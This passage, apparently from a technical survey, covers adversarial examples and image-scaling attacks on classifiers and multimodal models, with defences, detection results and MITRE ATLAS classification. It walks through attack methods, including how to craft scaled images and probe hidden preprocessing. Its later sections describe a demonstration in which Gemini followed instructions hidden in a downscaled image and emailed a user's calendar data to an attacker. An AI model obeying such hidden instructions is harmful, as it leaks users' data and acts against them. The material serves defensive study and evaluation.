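When an attack ignored the preprocessor, its distortion levelled off after about 10,000 queries and never fell to that of the improved attacks. But knowing the pipeline does not always remove the obstacle completely, as the figures for bilinear resizing show. The researchers also tested resizing, cropping and JPEG compression in sequence, using a different attack that aimed for a chosen label. Accounting for all three steps lowered the distortion from 283.1 to 153.7, compared with 19.1 for a classifier with no preprocessing.

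The attacker can identify an unknown preprocessor by guess and check. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one level in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any change to these images is likely to change at least one of the labels. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and alters both images in ways that it would erase. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. On models hosted by Hugging Face, this took about 49 queries on average for common resizing settings and 632 when the search covered every size from 200 to 800 pixels. The attacker has to do this only once per system.

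### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a defence, training a network on an equal mixture of ordinary digits and FGSM examples, which they recomputed as the weights changed. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size during training barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, it was still 81.4% confident on average.

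However, resisting FGSM is a weak test. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), later researchers found that networks trained on FGSM examples resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, even though a white-box attacker knows more. The cause was gradient masking. Training had made the gradient near each picture misleading, but the networks still misclassified some nearby pictures, and attackers could find these using another model. Training on examples from an iterated attack such as PGD reduces this problem but requires many more gradient computations.

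The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.80% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 62.12% when the attacks could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The best ordinary model reached 91.0% on unaltered pictures. Some of that difference comes from model design, but the 30 defended ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture.

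On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model scored 93.6% without an attack and 75.28% with changes of up to 8 steps. All these robust accuracies hold only up to the stated limit, and an attacker can reduce them further by making larger, more visible changes. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so current models may be more robust.

### Transforming the input

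The alternative is to add a preprocessing step that removes the adversarial change before it reaches the model. Common choices are JPEG compression, fewer colour levels and blurring. MITRE lists this defence in ATLAS as Predictive AI Input Restoration and asks for tests against adaptive adversaries, who know about the defence and design their attack around it.

Such tests matter because a transformation can block an attack algorithm without making the model any more accurate on adversarial inputs. For example, if a defence rounds colours to a few levels, a very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. The computed gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show FGSM which way to change the pixels. A slightly larger change can still move a pixel to the next level and cause the model to give a wrong answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this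 effect obfuscated gradients and found that it accounted for the apparent success of many defences.

If a defence applies a transformation with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can run the real transformation when computing the model's answer and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, a function that returns its input works, because the rounded value is close to the original. If the transformation is random, such as resizing each picture by a random amount, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws to find a change that works for most of them. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) concludes that adaptive attacks have made compression, colour reduction and blurring largely ineffective as defences.

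More elaborate transformations can introduce their own weaknesses. Some defenders train a second network to clean up the picture, but an attacker can target that network too. In one test in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021), adversarial pictures differed from the originals, on a measure that adds up the changes to all pixels, by an average of 7.51. After the cleaning network processed them, the difference rose to 18.68.

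A defence that leaves the input unchanged can fail an adaptive test just as badly. Defensive distillation, which retrains the network, had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

Transformations still have some value against attackers who can't compute gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues cite research in which small amounts of random noise hindered all the label-only attacks of the time. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that randomised defences work against black-box and gray-box attacks but fail against white-box ones. Keeping the weights secret may therefore give an operator some protection if the attacker has no good substitute model.

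### Recent results on multimodal models

Keeping the weights of large multimodal models secret no longer protects them much. Nie and colleagues tested ten commercial models with images computed only on open CLIP models, and sent the commercial models no queries during the computation. On average, 77.1% of the attacks steered the answer towards the target picture. The rates were 77.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1. An earlier method that used the same CLIP models averaged 36.2%, so much of the gain comes from a better attack. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models and sometimes strengthened the effect. The attack also got unsafe images past content moderation.

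For comparison, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists attack success rates from 2023 of 22% for Google's Bard, 26% for Microsoft's Bing and 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. The figures suggest that general progress in capability has not solved the problem, but they don't show that newer models are weaker, because the tests differed in their targets and methods.

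Even examples made on ordinary classifiers have some effect. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic correctly classified an average of 79.2% of unaltered pictures. The average fell to 56.8% with examples from the best earlier attack, computed on three classifiers that included a ResNet-50, and the paper's own method lowered it further.

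*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes another panda example, twelve years after the original. Chatbots from the same three companies all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog when queried through their normal web interfaces. This is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often the attack works, but in this case it did work through complete commercial pipelines.

### Classifying the case in ATLAS

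The 2014 panda falls under the White-Box Optimization sub-technique of Craft Adversarial Data (T0043) because Goodfellow and colleagues computed the change from GoogLeNet's weights. Using such a picture against a working classifier would add Evade AI Model (T0015). The panda meets MITRE's definition only if "input" means the model input, because the change existed only there. Later attacks that alter image files meet the definition on either reading, and in both cases the wrong label is a model error.

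HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack fall under Black-Box Optimization, and the images made with CLIP fall under Black-Box Transfer. Attacks made with the same downloaded weights can fall under different entries, depending on which model the victim runs. MITRE notes under Acquire Public AI Artifacts that an attacker who obtains pieces of the production model can use them directly to craft adversarial data. If the victim runs a different model, the attacker can use the downloaded one only as a substitute.

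The attacks on chatbots are harder to classify because ATLAS applies T0043 only to predictive models. The entries for language models mainly concern prompts, but a picture altered so that a chatbot calls a panda a dog contains no instruction for the model to follow. T0043 with Black-Box Transfer still describes the method best.

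## Images that change content when a classifier's software shrinks them

An image-scaling attack hides a small picture inside a larger one. A person who opens the file sees the large picture, and the hidden one appears only when software shrinks the image to the model's input size. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* with a picture of a sheep. They gave an altered version, 672 by 224 pixels, to a sample classification program from Caffe, a deep-learning framework. Caffe shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels, which turned it into a picture of a wolf, and the model labelled it "White Wolf".

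The attack depends on the model correctly classifying the shrunken picture it receives, so a more accurate classifier may make the attack more reliable. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) explained why the attack works and tested defences. They checked whether a classifier gave the shrunken attack picture the same label as the picture the attacker had meant to hide.

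### The attacker's problem

The attacker starts with two pictures. S is the large source picture that people should see, and T is the small target picture that the model should receive. The attacker looks for the change Δ (delta) to S that solves this problem:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖_∞ ≤ ε.

The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and keeping it small makes S + Δ look like S. Under the condition, no pixel value in the scaled image may differ from T by more than a tolerance ε. Xiao and colleagues set ε at 1% of the maximum value, or about 2.5 levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. Every value of S + Δ in such an image must also stay between 0 and 255.

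In the notation f_θ(p(x)), the crafted file x′ is S + Δ, and scaling is one step of p. Neither the model f nor its weights θ appear in the problem of finding Δ, so the attacker can compute x′ without a model. The fast gradient sign method, by contrast, needs a gradient that depends on θ.

In a weaker form of the attack, the attacker specifies only T and accepts any large picture that looks different from it. The large picture tends to be meaningless and easy to spot, so most research deals with the form in which the attacker specifies both pictures.

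### Twelve pixels reduced to three

Take a row of twelve pixels, all light grey with a value of 200, that the software shrinks to three. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each group of four, say the first, fifth and ninth, and ignores the other nine. Suppose the attacker wants the output to be 50, 120 and 80. They give those values to the three pixels and leave the rest alone:

50, 200, 200, 200, 120, 200, 200, 200, 80, 200, 200, 200.

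The output now matches the target exactly. The changes are −150, −80 and −120, and their squares add up to 43,300. No smaller change gives this output, because altering any of the other nine pixels would increase the sum without affecting it. If the attacker accepts an error of 10 levels, the changes shrink to −140, −70 and −110 and the sum falls to 36,600.

A picture shrinks in two directions, so the attacker needs to change an even smaller share of its pixels. When the software reduces both width and height by a factor of four, nearest-neighbour scaling reads one pixel from each block of 16. Changing that pixel from 200 to 50 lowers the block's average brightness only to about 191. At normal viewing size, a person sees something close to that average, perhaps with a little grain, but the attacker has chosen every pixel of the shrunken image.

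Area scaling replaces each block with the average of all its pixels. To lower the average of a 16-pixel block from 200 to 50, the attacker has to remove 2,400 levels in total. Taking 150 from every pixel makes the squared change 16 times as large as before. The attacker could instead change as few pixels as possible, but a pixel at 200 can lose only 200 levels, so 12 of the 16 would have to turn black. Either way, a person sees a dark block, and over the whole picture the wolf becomes visible.

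### Solving the problem for real software

Bilinear and bicubic scaling mix several pixels, so the attacker can't simply overwrite a few values. Xiao and colleagues handled this by writing the resizer as a product of matrices:

scale(A) = L · A · R.

Here A is one colour channel of the large picture, and L and R contain the weights with which the software combines its rows and columns. These weights are fixed in the resizer and are unrelated to the model's weights. The software examined shrinks a picture horizontally and then vertically, so the attacker works in the opposite order. The attacker first computes an intermediate picture, with the final width but the full height, that shrinks vertically to T, and then computes a full-size picture that shrinks horizontally to the intermediate one. Each column in the first stage, and each row in the second, is a separate small problem that standard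 optimisation software can solve.

The attacker can find L and R without reading source code. They create a black picture with a white diagonal, which is an identity matrix multiplied by 255, and shrink it in one direction. Dividing the result by 255 gives the matrix of weights, apart from rounding. For example, when Pillow's bilinear method shrinks four pixels to two, the first output pixel is 3/7 of the first input pixel plus 3/7 of the second and 1/7 of the third.

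### Scaling factor and kernel width

Quiring and colleagues traced the attack to aliasing, a well-known problem in signal processing. Shrinking a picture means sampling it at regular intervals. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Aliasing occurs when the signal contains finer detail, so that quite different signals can produce the same samples. The attacker adds fine detail at exactly the sampling interval, which a person hardly notices but which determines what the shrunken picture shows.

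Most resizers reduce aliasing by blending neighbouring pixels. The kernel is the set of weights they use for this, and its width σ (sigma) is the number of source pixels it spans in one direction. The scaling factor β (beta) is the width of the source divided by the width of the output, which is also the distance between samples. If β is larger than σ, the software skips some pixels entirely. The share r of source pixels that affect the output is at most

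r ≤ (σ_h σ_v) / (β_h β_v),

where h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. With nearest-neighbour scaling (σ = 1) and a factor of four, this gives the one pixel in 16 from the example. An attacker who doubles the width and height of the source picture cuts the share to a quarter.

The table applies this formula to a picture shrunk from 1,024 to 224 pixels in each direction, a factor of about 4.6. The researchers got the kernel widths by reading the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0.

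| Scaling method | Kernel width in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Largest share of pixels used | Kernel width in Pillow | Largest share of pixels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 4.8% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 19% | 2β, about 9 | All |
| Bicubic | 4 | 77% | 4β, about 18 | All |
| Area | β, about 4.6 | All | β, about 4.6 | All |

The share understates the danger for bicubic scaling because pixels near the edge of the kernel have very little weight, so the attacker can concentrate on those near the centre.

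Some picture sizes make the attack easier. According to the 2023 detection study by Quiring and colleagues, OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest-neighbour scaling whenever the factor is an odd whole number, even if the developer selected another method. The sheep picture was exactly three times as wide as the model's input, so Caffe's bilinear resizer, which comes from OpenCV, probably copied one column in three.

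Pillow widens its kernel as the scaling factor grows, for every method except nearest-neighbour. PyTorch uses Pillow with bilinear scaling by default, so an ordinary PyTorch classifier of the time already had considerable protection. Classifiers that used the default bilinear scaling of Caffe or TensorFlow lacked this protection, although all three frameworks call the method bilinear.

### What people notice

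To test this account, Quiring and colleagues took 600 photographs from ImageNet and hid a randomly chosen picture of something else in each. They used scaling factors from 2 to 10 and a standard classifier, VGG19. The attacks gave the intended result for almost every combination of library and scaling method. The exception was Pillow's bilinear method, where the success rate was 87% because the attack software sometimes found no solution.

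The researchers then showed attack images to 36 people and asked what they could see. Most participants missed the hidden content in images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling factor exceeded 5, but participants always noticed it in those made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. A good resizer forces an attacker to make the content visible to people, but it can't stop the attacker from choosing what the model receives, since anyone can upload a picture of a wolf.

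People who are not expecting a hidden picture may do worse than these participants, who were asked to name what they saw. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) describes a survey in which people looked at a badly performing neural network without knowing that someone had attacked its image data. Few detected the attack. Even after the researchers revealed it, the survey participants could not reliably tell the attacked pictures from the ordinary ones.

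The choice of pictures also limits the attacker. Xiao and colleagues point out that hiding a black target in a white source leaves dark dots that anyone can see. Cropping, blurring or rotating a picture before resizing it can also spoil the attack, although an attacker who knows the exact steps can often allow for them.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs only the scaling method and the target size, not the model's weights or training data. Because popular models use only a few input sizes and libraries offer only a few scaling methods, the attacker can often guess both.

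Xiao and colleagues showed how to find both the size and the method by sending queries. They tested the image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, none of which disclosed its preprocessing. Each probe was a large white picture that concealed a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat. Each animal would appear only when the picture was shrunk with one combination of size and method, so an answer of "zebra" would identify the zebra's combination. The researchers considered 100 sizes, two libraries and three methods, or 600 combinations. With four combinations in each probe, 150 probes covered them all in several minutes at most. The later guess-and-check technique of Sitawarin and colleagues needs fewer queries for common settings.

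The probes indicated an input width of 227 pixels for Azure, 256 for Baidu and 224 for Aliyun and Tencent. The researchers then hid one picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of which showed sheep or similar animals. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top answer for all 935. Azure, which returns several kinds of description, included "sheep" among its tags with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the pictures. The three Chinese companies confirmed the problem and began to fix it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions, so the results describe the services as they were in 2019.

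MITRE's ATLAS mitigation M0017 suggests serving models from the cloud instead of users' devices. It also suggests computing the model's features there, to prevent "gray-box" attacks by people who have access to the preprocessing methods. The experiments on cloud services suggest that this does little to stop image-scaling attacks, because a short series of queries revealed the preprocessing details that the operators had kept hidden. M0017 protects the weights better, because there are far too many to guess.

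The research does not show how often attackers use this method. In a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020), Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers behind the 2020 analysis, said that no cases had been reported. Since the attack is hard to see, some may have gone unnoticed.

### Safer resizing

The most direct defence is to use area scaling, or a library such as Pillow that widens its kernels. Quiring and colleagues tested both against adaptive attackers.

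The tests against Pillow used pictures with a scaling factor between 4 and 5. To keep the hidden picture from showing, the attacker could change two pixels freely and the rest by at most 10 levels. The success rate fell to zero for bilinear scaling and to 0.83% for bicubic, or one picture in 120. That picture showed obvious traces of the hidden one.

The researchers attacked area scaling with both approaches from the worked example, spreading the change over a whole block and concentrating it on a few pixels. All the attacks delivered the intended content to the model, but none kept it hidden. The concentrated attack usually had to change about half of the pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of similarity on which 25 decibels or more means a close match, averaged 8.6 decibels for the spread-out change and 6.7 for the concentrated one. A ratio of 8.6 corresponds to a typical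 change of about 95 levels out of 255. Choosing a source picture that already resembled the target helped somewhat, but the target remained visible.

These resizers still let the manipulated pixels contribute a little to the small picture. The model no longer receives a clear image of a wolf, but the remaining noise can prevent it from recognising the sheep. Area scaling is also slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, and its uniform blending can remove detail that a model needs.

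The researchers therefore designed a filter that repairs the picture before it reaches the resizer. It has three steps.

1. From the scaling method and target size, work out which pixels the resizer will read.
2. For each of these pixels, collect the surrounding pixels in a window twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling factor, leaving out any others that the resizer will read.
3. Replace the pixel with the median of the collected values.

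In the row of twelve, the fifth pixel has the manipulated value 120, but its neighbours are all 200, so the median filter restores it to 200. To change the median, an attacker must change about half the pixels in the window. The filter stopped every standard attack, and the classifier gave the original answer for at least 99.6% of the attacked pictures. In the adaptive tests, the filter worked until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, although changing 20% left clear traces. Running the filter took roughly a tenth as long as running VGG19.

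In *Decamouflage*, Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020) object that a new resizing method can cause compatibility problems and that reconstruction can reduce the quality of ordinary pictures. The first objection is serious, because *SysNoise* found that models lose accuracy when the resizer changes. The second is weaker for the median filter, since the classifier's answers stayed correct for about 99% of unmodified pictures. With a faster version of the filter, which copies a random neighbouring pixel instead of computing the median, the figure was only 89% to 98%.

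Defences against classical adversarial examples, such as the models in the *VanillaBench* comparison, have not achieved anything comparable. Quiring and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a resizer is simple enough to analyse completely, while a deep network is not.

### Detecting attack pictures

Detection is useful even with a safer resizer, which stops the attack but does not show that anyone has tried it. It also helps operators who want to search an existing collection for altered pictures or who cannot change a closed system.

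Xiao and colleagues suggested detecting these attacks by shrinking a picture, enlarging it to its original size and comparing it with the original. A photograph of a sheep comes back as a blurred sheep, but an attack picture that looks like a sheep comes back as a wolf. They compared the pictures' histograms, which count how many pixels have each level of brightness. In one example, the similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for an attack. They also tried a measure based on how far pixels of each brightness lie from the centre of the picture.

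*Decamouflage* combines three methods. The first also shrinks and enlarges the picture, but compares the results pixel by pixel or by structure. The second replaces each small block with its darkest pixel, which tends to bring out the hidden picture. The third looks for bright points in the picture's frequency spectrum, which shows how much fine and coarse detail the picture contains. Kim and colleagues chose their thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. The combined system was 99.9% accurate when the defender knew the attack algorithm and 99.8% when they did not. A check took less than 174 milliseconds on an ordinary PC.

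Parts of this system did less well in later tests. In 2023, Quiring and colleagues compared 19 variants of detection methods. They used 585 ordinary photographs and 585 attack pictures for each of seven combinations of library and scaling method. Half of the pictures were used to set thresholds that would flag about 1% of ordinary photographs, and the other half were used for testing. The table gives the average accuracy of selected methods, first when the hidden picture replaced the whole image and then when it changed only a small area. Random guessing would score 50%.

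| Detection method | Whole picture changed | Small area changed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of spectral peaks from expected positions | 100.0% | 81.0% |
| Strength of the spectrum at expected positions | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with a median-filtered copy | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compare histograms | 98.9% | 50.4% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compare pixels | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Darkest-pixel filter, compare structure | 85.2% | 49.8% |
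| Count of spectral peaks anywhere | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The two most accurate methods use the regular spacing of the pixels that the attacker alters, which produces peaks at predictable places in the spectrum. For a picture that shrinks from 1,024 to 224 pixels, the peaks lie 224 and 448 positions from the centre in each direction. *Decamouflage* counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum, but ordinary photographs can have peaks too. The 2023 comparison covers the methods individually and in new combinations, so it does not directly contradict the accuracy that Kim and colleagues reported for their complete system.

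Kim and colleagues rejected histograms as unsuitable, but the later study found them almost 99% accurate when the whole picture changed. Histograms are easy to evade, however. Quiring and Rieck adjusted the hidden picture so that its distribution of brightness nearly matched the source's, which largely removed the difference between the histograms. They were studying poisoned training data, where a hidden change may cover only a corner of the picture.

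Adaptive attackers reversed the ranking in the 2023 study, where methods based on the frequency spectrum failed and methods that compare pixels remained robust. Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds together. An operator who only wants to stop the attack would do better to change the resizer, because that defence does not depend on a threshold.

### Attacks that use the resizer and the model together

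The attacks described so far exploit the resizer but not weaknesses in the model. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* targets both as parts of one system, combining image scaling with query-based attacks such as HopSkipJump.

In the improved attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacker first uses queries to find a small adversarial picture, such as a sheep that the classifier labels "wolf", and uses it as the target T. Because S and T show the same sheep, the required change is small, and the resizer lets the attacker make it in relatively few pixels. A person who looked at the model input would see a sheep, so the wrong answer is a model error, but the attacker needed the resizer's weakness to keep the change in the large file so small.

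Area scaling protects less well against this attack than against a hidden wolf. The attacker must alter more pixels, but the changes can still be faint because the small picture needs only a faint change. A defence tested only against hidden pictures of unrelated things can therefore look stronger than it is.

The image the model receives can also be a mixture. In one test, Quiring and colleagues used target pictures that mixed 70% of the source with 30% of an unrelated image. If the mixture is a sheep with a pale wolf over it, two people might disagree about what it shows, and then it is unclear whether the model has made a mistake.

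"Pipeline attack" and "adversarial example" are better understood as names for two causes, which can both contribute to one result. Replacing the resizer or the model helps to separate them. An attack that works on several unrelated models but fails with a safer resizer exploits the preprocessing p. One that works with any resizer but fails on other models exploits the learned function f_θ. An attack that needs both the original resizer and the original model depends on both. The test is imperfect because some adversarial examples transfer between models.

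*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes another mixed case, a system that hides content from models that take both images and text, and revises each image based on the target model's responses. It succeeded 84.5% of the time across different scaling factors, compared with an average of 32.1% for attacks without such revision. Feedback clearly helped, but the rates alone do not show whether the system was learning about the resizer, the model or both.

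### Attacks that begin inside the camera

A digital camera's sensor produces raw values, which software or a special chip turns into red, green and blue pixels by correcting colours, filling in missing values and removing noise. In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) applied the image-scaling attack before this processing, altering the raw values so that the finished photograph looked normal but changed into something else when software shrank it.

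If h is the camera's processing, the model receives scale(h(x)) instead of scale(x). Li and Chen searched for raw values that kept the altered photograph close to the original and the shrunken photograph close to the target. If the camera's processing was simple enough, they computed its gradient and followed it step by step. Otherwise they trained a neural network to imitate the camera and used that network's gradient. They report high success rates in both settings.

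This method closely resembles the computation of a classical adversarial example, and both can use a substitute model. But it computes the gradient through the camera's processing and the resizer, without using the classifier's weights. An attack that uses gradients therefore doesn't necessarily target the classifier.

The attacker also needs access to the raw data, which is much harder to get than permission to upload a photograph. The threat matters most for devices that process their own camera images, such as cars. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists image scaling among the steps that attackers can exploit and finds little security research on this layer compared with others. It also mentions processing the same raw image in several ways as a possible defence.

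### Which ATLAS entry fits

The attack by Xiao and colleagues, like others that exploit only the resizer, belongs under Craft Adversarial Data (T0043) without a sub-technique, and under Evade AI Model (T0015) for its effect. They call their tests on local software "white-box" and those on cloud services "black-box", which can suggest a sub-technique, but they mean knowledge of the resizer, whereas MITRE means access to the model. *Decamouflage* uses "white-box" in a third sense, for a setting where the defender knows the attack algorithm.

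The Black-Box Optimization sub-technique does not fit the 150 queries to each cloud service, because the attackers used them to identify the preprocessing and not to find an input that the model would get wrong. They then computed the images on their own computers. If an attacker also searches for model errors, as in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Black-Box Optimization applies to that part of the work.

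Xiao and colleagues also displayed the altered sheep picture in mainstream web browsers, which shrink pictures to fit a page, and found that scaling could deceive the person looking at the screen. They warn that two people using different browsers could see different terms in the same scanned contract. The resizing flaw is the same, but no AI model is involved, so the catalogue, including T0043, does not cover this experiment.

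## Hidden instructions that appear when Gemini products downscale an image

An image-scaling attack can hide written instructions in an image. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that such instructions could reach Google's Gemini models through several products. The user saw a harmless image, but the model received a smaller version in which the instructions appeared. In one test, the model followed them and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker.

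### How the calendar data got out

The test used Gemini CLI, a program for using Gemini from a terminal. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications such as calendars and email. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models access to outside tools. Zapier's default configuration marked its tools as trusted, so Gemini CLI ran them without asking the user.

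The attack had four steps.

1. The user gave Gemini CLI an image that looked harmless. The program showed no preview of what the model would receive.
2. The software shrank the image, which made the hidden instruction legible.
3. Gemini read the instruction and followed it as if the user had written it.
4. Using Zapier's tools, Gemini took data from the user's Google Calendar and emailed it to the attacker. No request for confirmation appeared.

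This is a content mismatch, because the instruction appeared only in the model input. Gemini read that input correctly but treated text in a picture as a request from its user.

Trail of Bits illustrates the change with a picture that has large dark areas. When software shrinks the picture, those areas turn red and black text appears in them. The attacker has more freedom here than when hiding a wolf from a classifier, because the letters only need enough contrast to be legible.

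### Downscaling, obedience and automatic approval

For the theft to work, the software had to shrink the image in a way that changed its content, the model had to follow text it found in an image, and the program had to run tool calls without confirmation.

Each of these can occur without the others. If nothing shrinks the image, an attacker can still write the instruction in plain view and hope the user doesn't look closely. If the model reports the hidden text instead of obeying it, the user and the model still see different images, but no data leaks. If the program asks before each tool call, the user can refuse to send an email to a stranger, although the hidden text may still distort the model's answer.

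Only the downscaling is part of the preprocessing p. Whether the model follows instructions written in an image depends on the learned function f_θ. Automatic approval happens in the software that acts on the model's output, and the expression f_θ(p(x)) does not include that software.

An attack on a classifier succeeds once the image is downscaled, because the classifier always returns a label and the hidden picture determines which one. An attack on a language model is less certain to succeed, because the model may not follow the hidden instruction. But it can do much more harm, since the attacker can request any action that the connected tools allow.

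### The products tested

Besides Gemini CLI, the attack worked on these products:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's web interface for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, which the researchers reached through a separate command-line program called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

Vertex AI Studio displays the full-size image, so even a careful user doesn't see the downscaled version that the model receives. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* lists the same products. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its tests show that the attack is possible on these products but not how reliably it works. The firm also says that the problem extends far beyond these products, but names no others.

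The researchers had to identify each product's scaling method before they could attack it, because text that becomes legible under one method, or under one software library's version of it, may not appear under another. They submitted test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and could usually identify the method and library from the distortions that each typically produces.

### Do current models still shrink images?

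Trail of Bits says newer AI systems use fixed input sizes less often than older classifiers did, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. It expects phones and other small devices to be more exposed, because they use fixed sizes more often and their standard tools include weak scaling methods.

Some models that accept large images, such as Pixtral and the Qwen family, also shrink any image that would exceed their limit on image tokens, according to *Can't Find Waldo* (2026).

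Other models receive a large image in pieces. *Shape and Substance* (2026) describes how LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL divide the image into an m × n grid and add a downscaled copy of the whole, for a total of (m × n) + 1 pictures. An attacker's text could appear in the downscaled copy while the more detailed grid pieces still showed the harmless image. The model would then receive two conflicting versions, and it is unclear which would influence its answer more.

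### Google's response

AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a news summary for investors, reports that Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its default, secure configuration. Google reasoned that the attack succeeds only if a user overrides the default safety settings. This account is second-hand, so Google's original statement may have been more precise.

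Trail of Bits, however, says that it used a default configuration. Both statements can be true, because Trail of Bits means Zapier's default and Google apparently means its own. A user who accepts Zapier's default settings turns off Google's confirmation step, perhaps without realising it. Google's argument also covers only tool calls, but in Vertex AI Studio the model can receive different content from what the user sees even if it has no tools.

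Google does not appear to have announced any change to how its products shrink images, but it did later tighten one form of automatic approval. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode had run every tool call automatically and ignored the user's list of permitted tools, so malicious text in a GitHub issue, for example, could make the program run commands. This mode is separate from the trust setting in the calendar demonstration, so the change may not prevent that theft.

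Google took a similar position on another hidden-text attack. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) describes prompts hidden in emails and calendar invitations. Google dismissed the attack as social engineering, leaving users responsible for protecting themselves.

### *Chameleon* and its success rates

The demonstration did not show how often such attacks succeed. Zeeshan and Satti tried to measure this with *Chameleon*, a system that uses feedback to revise each altered photograph for up to 50 rounds. They tested it on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 images.

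The success rates of 84.5% with feedback and 32.1% without it come from the paper's abstract. The results section instead gives 87 successes in 100 trials with a simple step-by-step search, and 91 in 100 with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates. That section has no results for attacks without feedback, so readers cannot check the 32.1% figure or see which attacks it refers to.

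It is also doubtful that *Chameleon* depends on image scaling. Its success rate was between 86% and 92% for all three scaling methods tested. Zeeshan and Satti take this as evidence that the attack works on many pipelines. But Trail of Bits needed different images for different scaling methods, and an attack that works equally well with any method may be misleading the model without relying on scaling. The paper does not include a test without resizing, which would have helped settle the question.

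It is also unclear whether the model read hidden instructions. The paper reports how often the changes led to unintended classifications or responses, and these rates are identical to the success rates, so "success" may include any wrong answer.

The claim that people cannot see the changes is also weak. The average differences between original and altered images correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 21 and 23 decibels for the two search methods, below the 25 decibels that Quiring and colleagues treated as a close match. The paper reports no test with human viewers. *Chameleon* is evidence that repeated queries can change one model's answers to altered images, but it is little guide to how often a hidden instruction would work.

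### Text that models read only in a small image

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more careful test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They trained an image generator to hide short commands, such as "PRINT PWNED", in detailed scenes like dense foliage or woven fabric. During training, they kept only images in which the open model Qwen2.5-VL missed the command at 512 by 512 pixels but read it at 64 by 64.

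They then combined 30 commands with 10 scenes to make 300 test images and tested four commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model to describe the image and report any visible text. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each answer contained the command, without access to the images. An attack succeeded if the tested model did not report the command from the full-size image but did report it from the shrunken one.

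The average success rate was 58.75%, ranging from 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus. QR-Monster, an existing generator, averaged 41.08%, but its developers did not design it for this task. The result therefore does not show how the new method compares with earlier image-scaling attacks.

These rates measure how often the models read the hidden instructions, not how often they followed them. The question also asked the models to look for text, which an ordinary user might not do. Success fell sharply when the researchers shrank the same images less.

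| Width and height after shrinking from 512 pixels | Reduction factor | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 1.5 | 5.60% |

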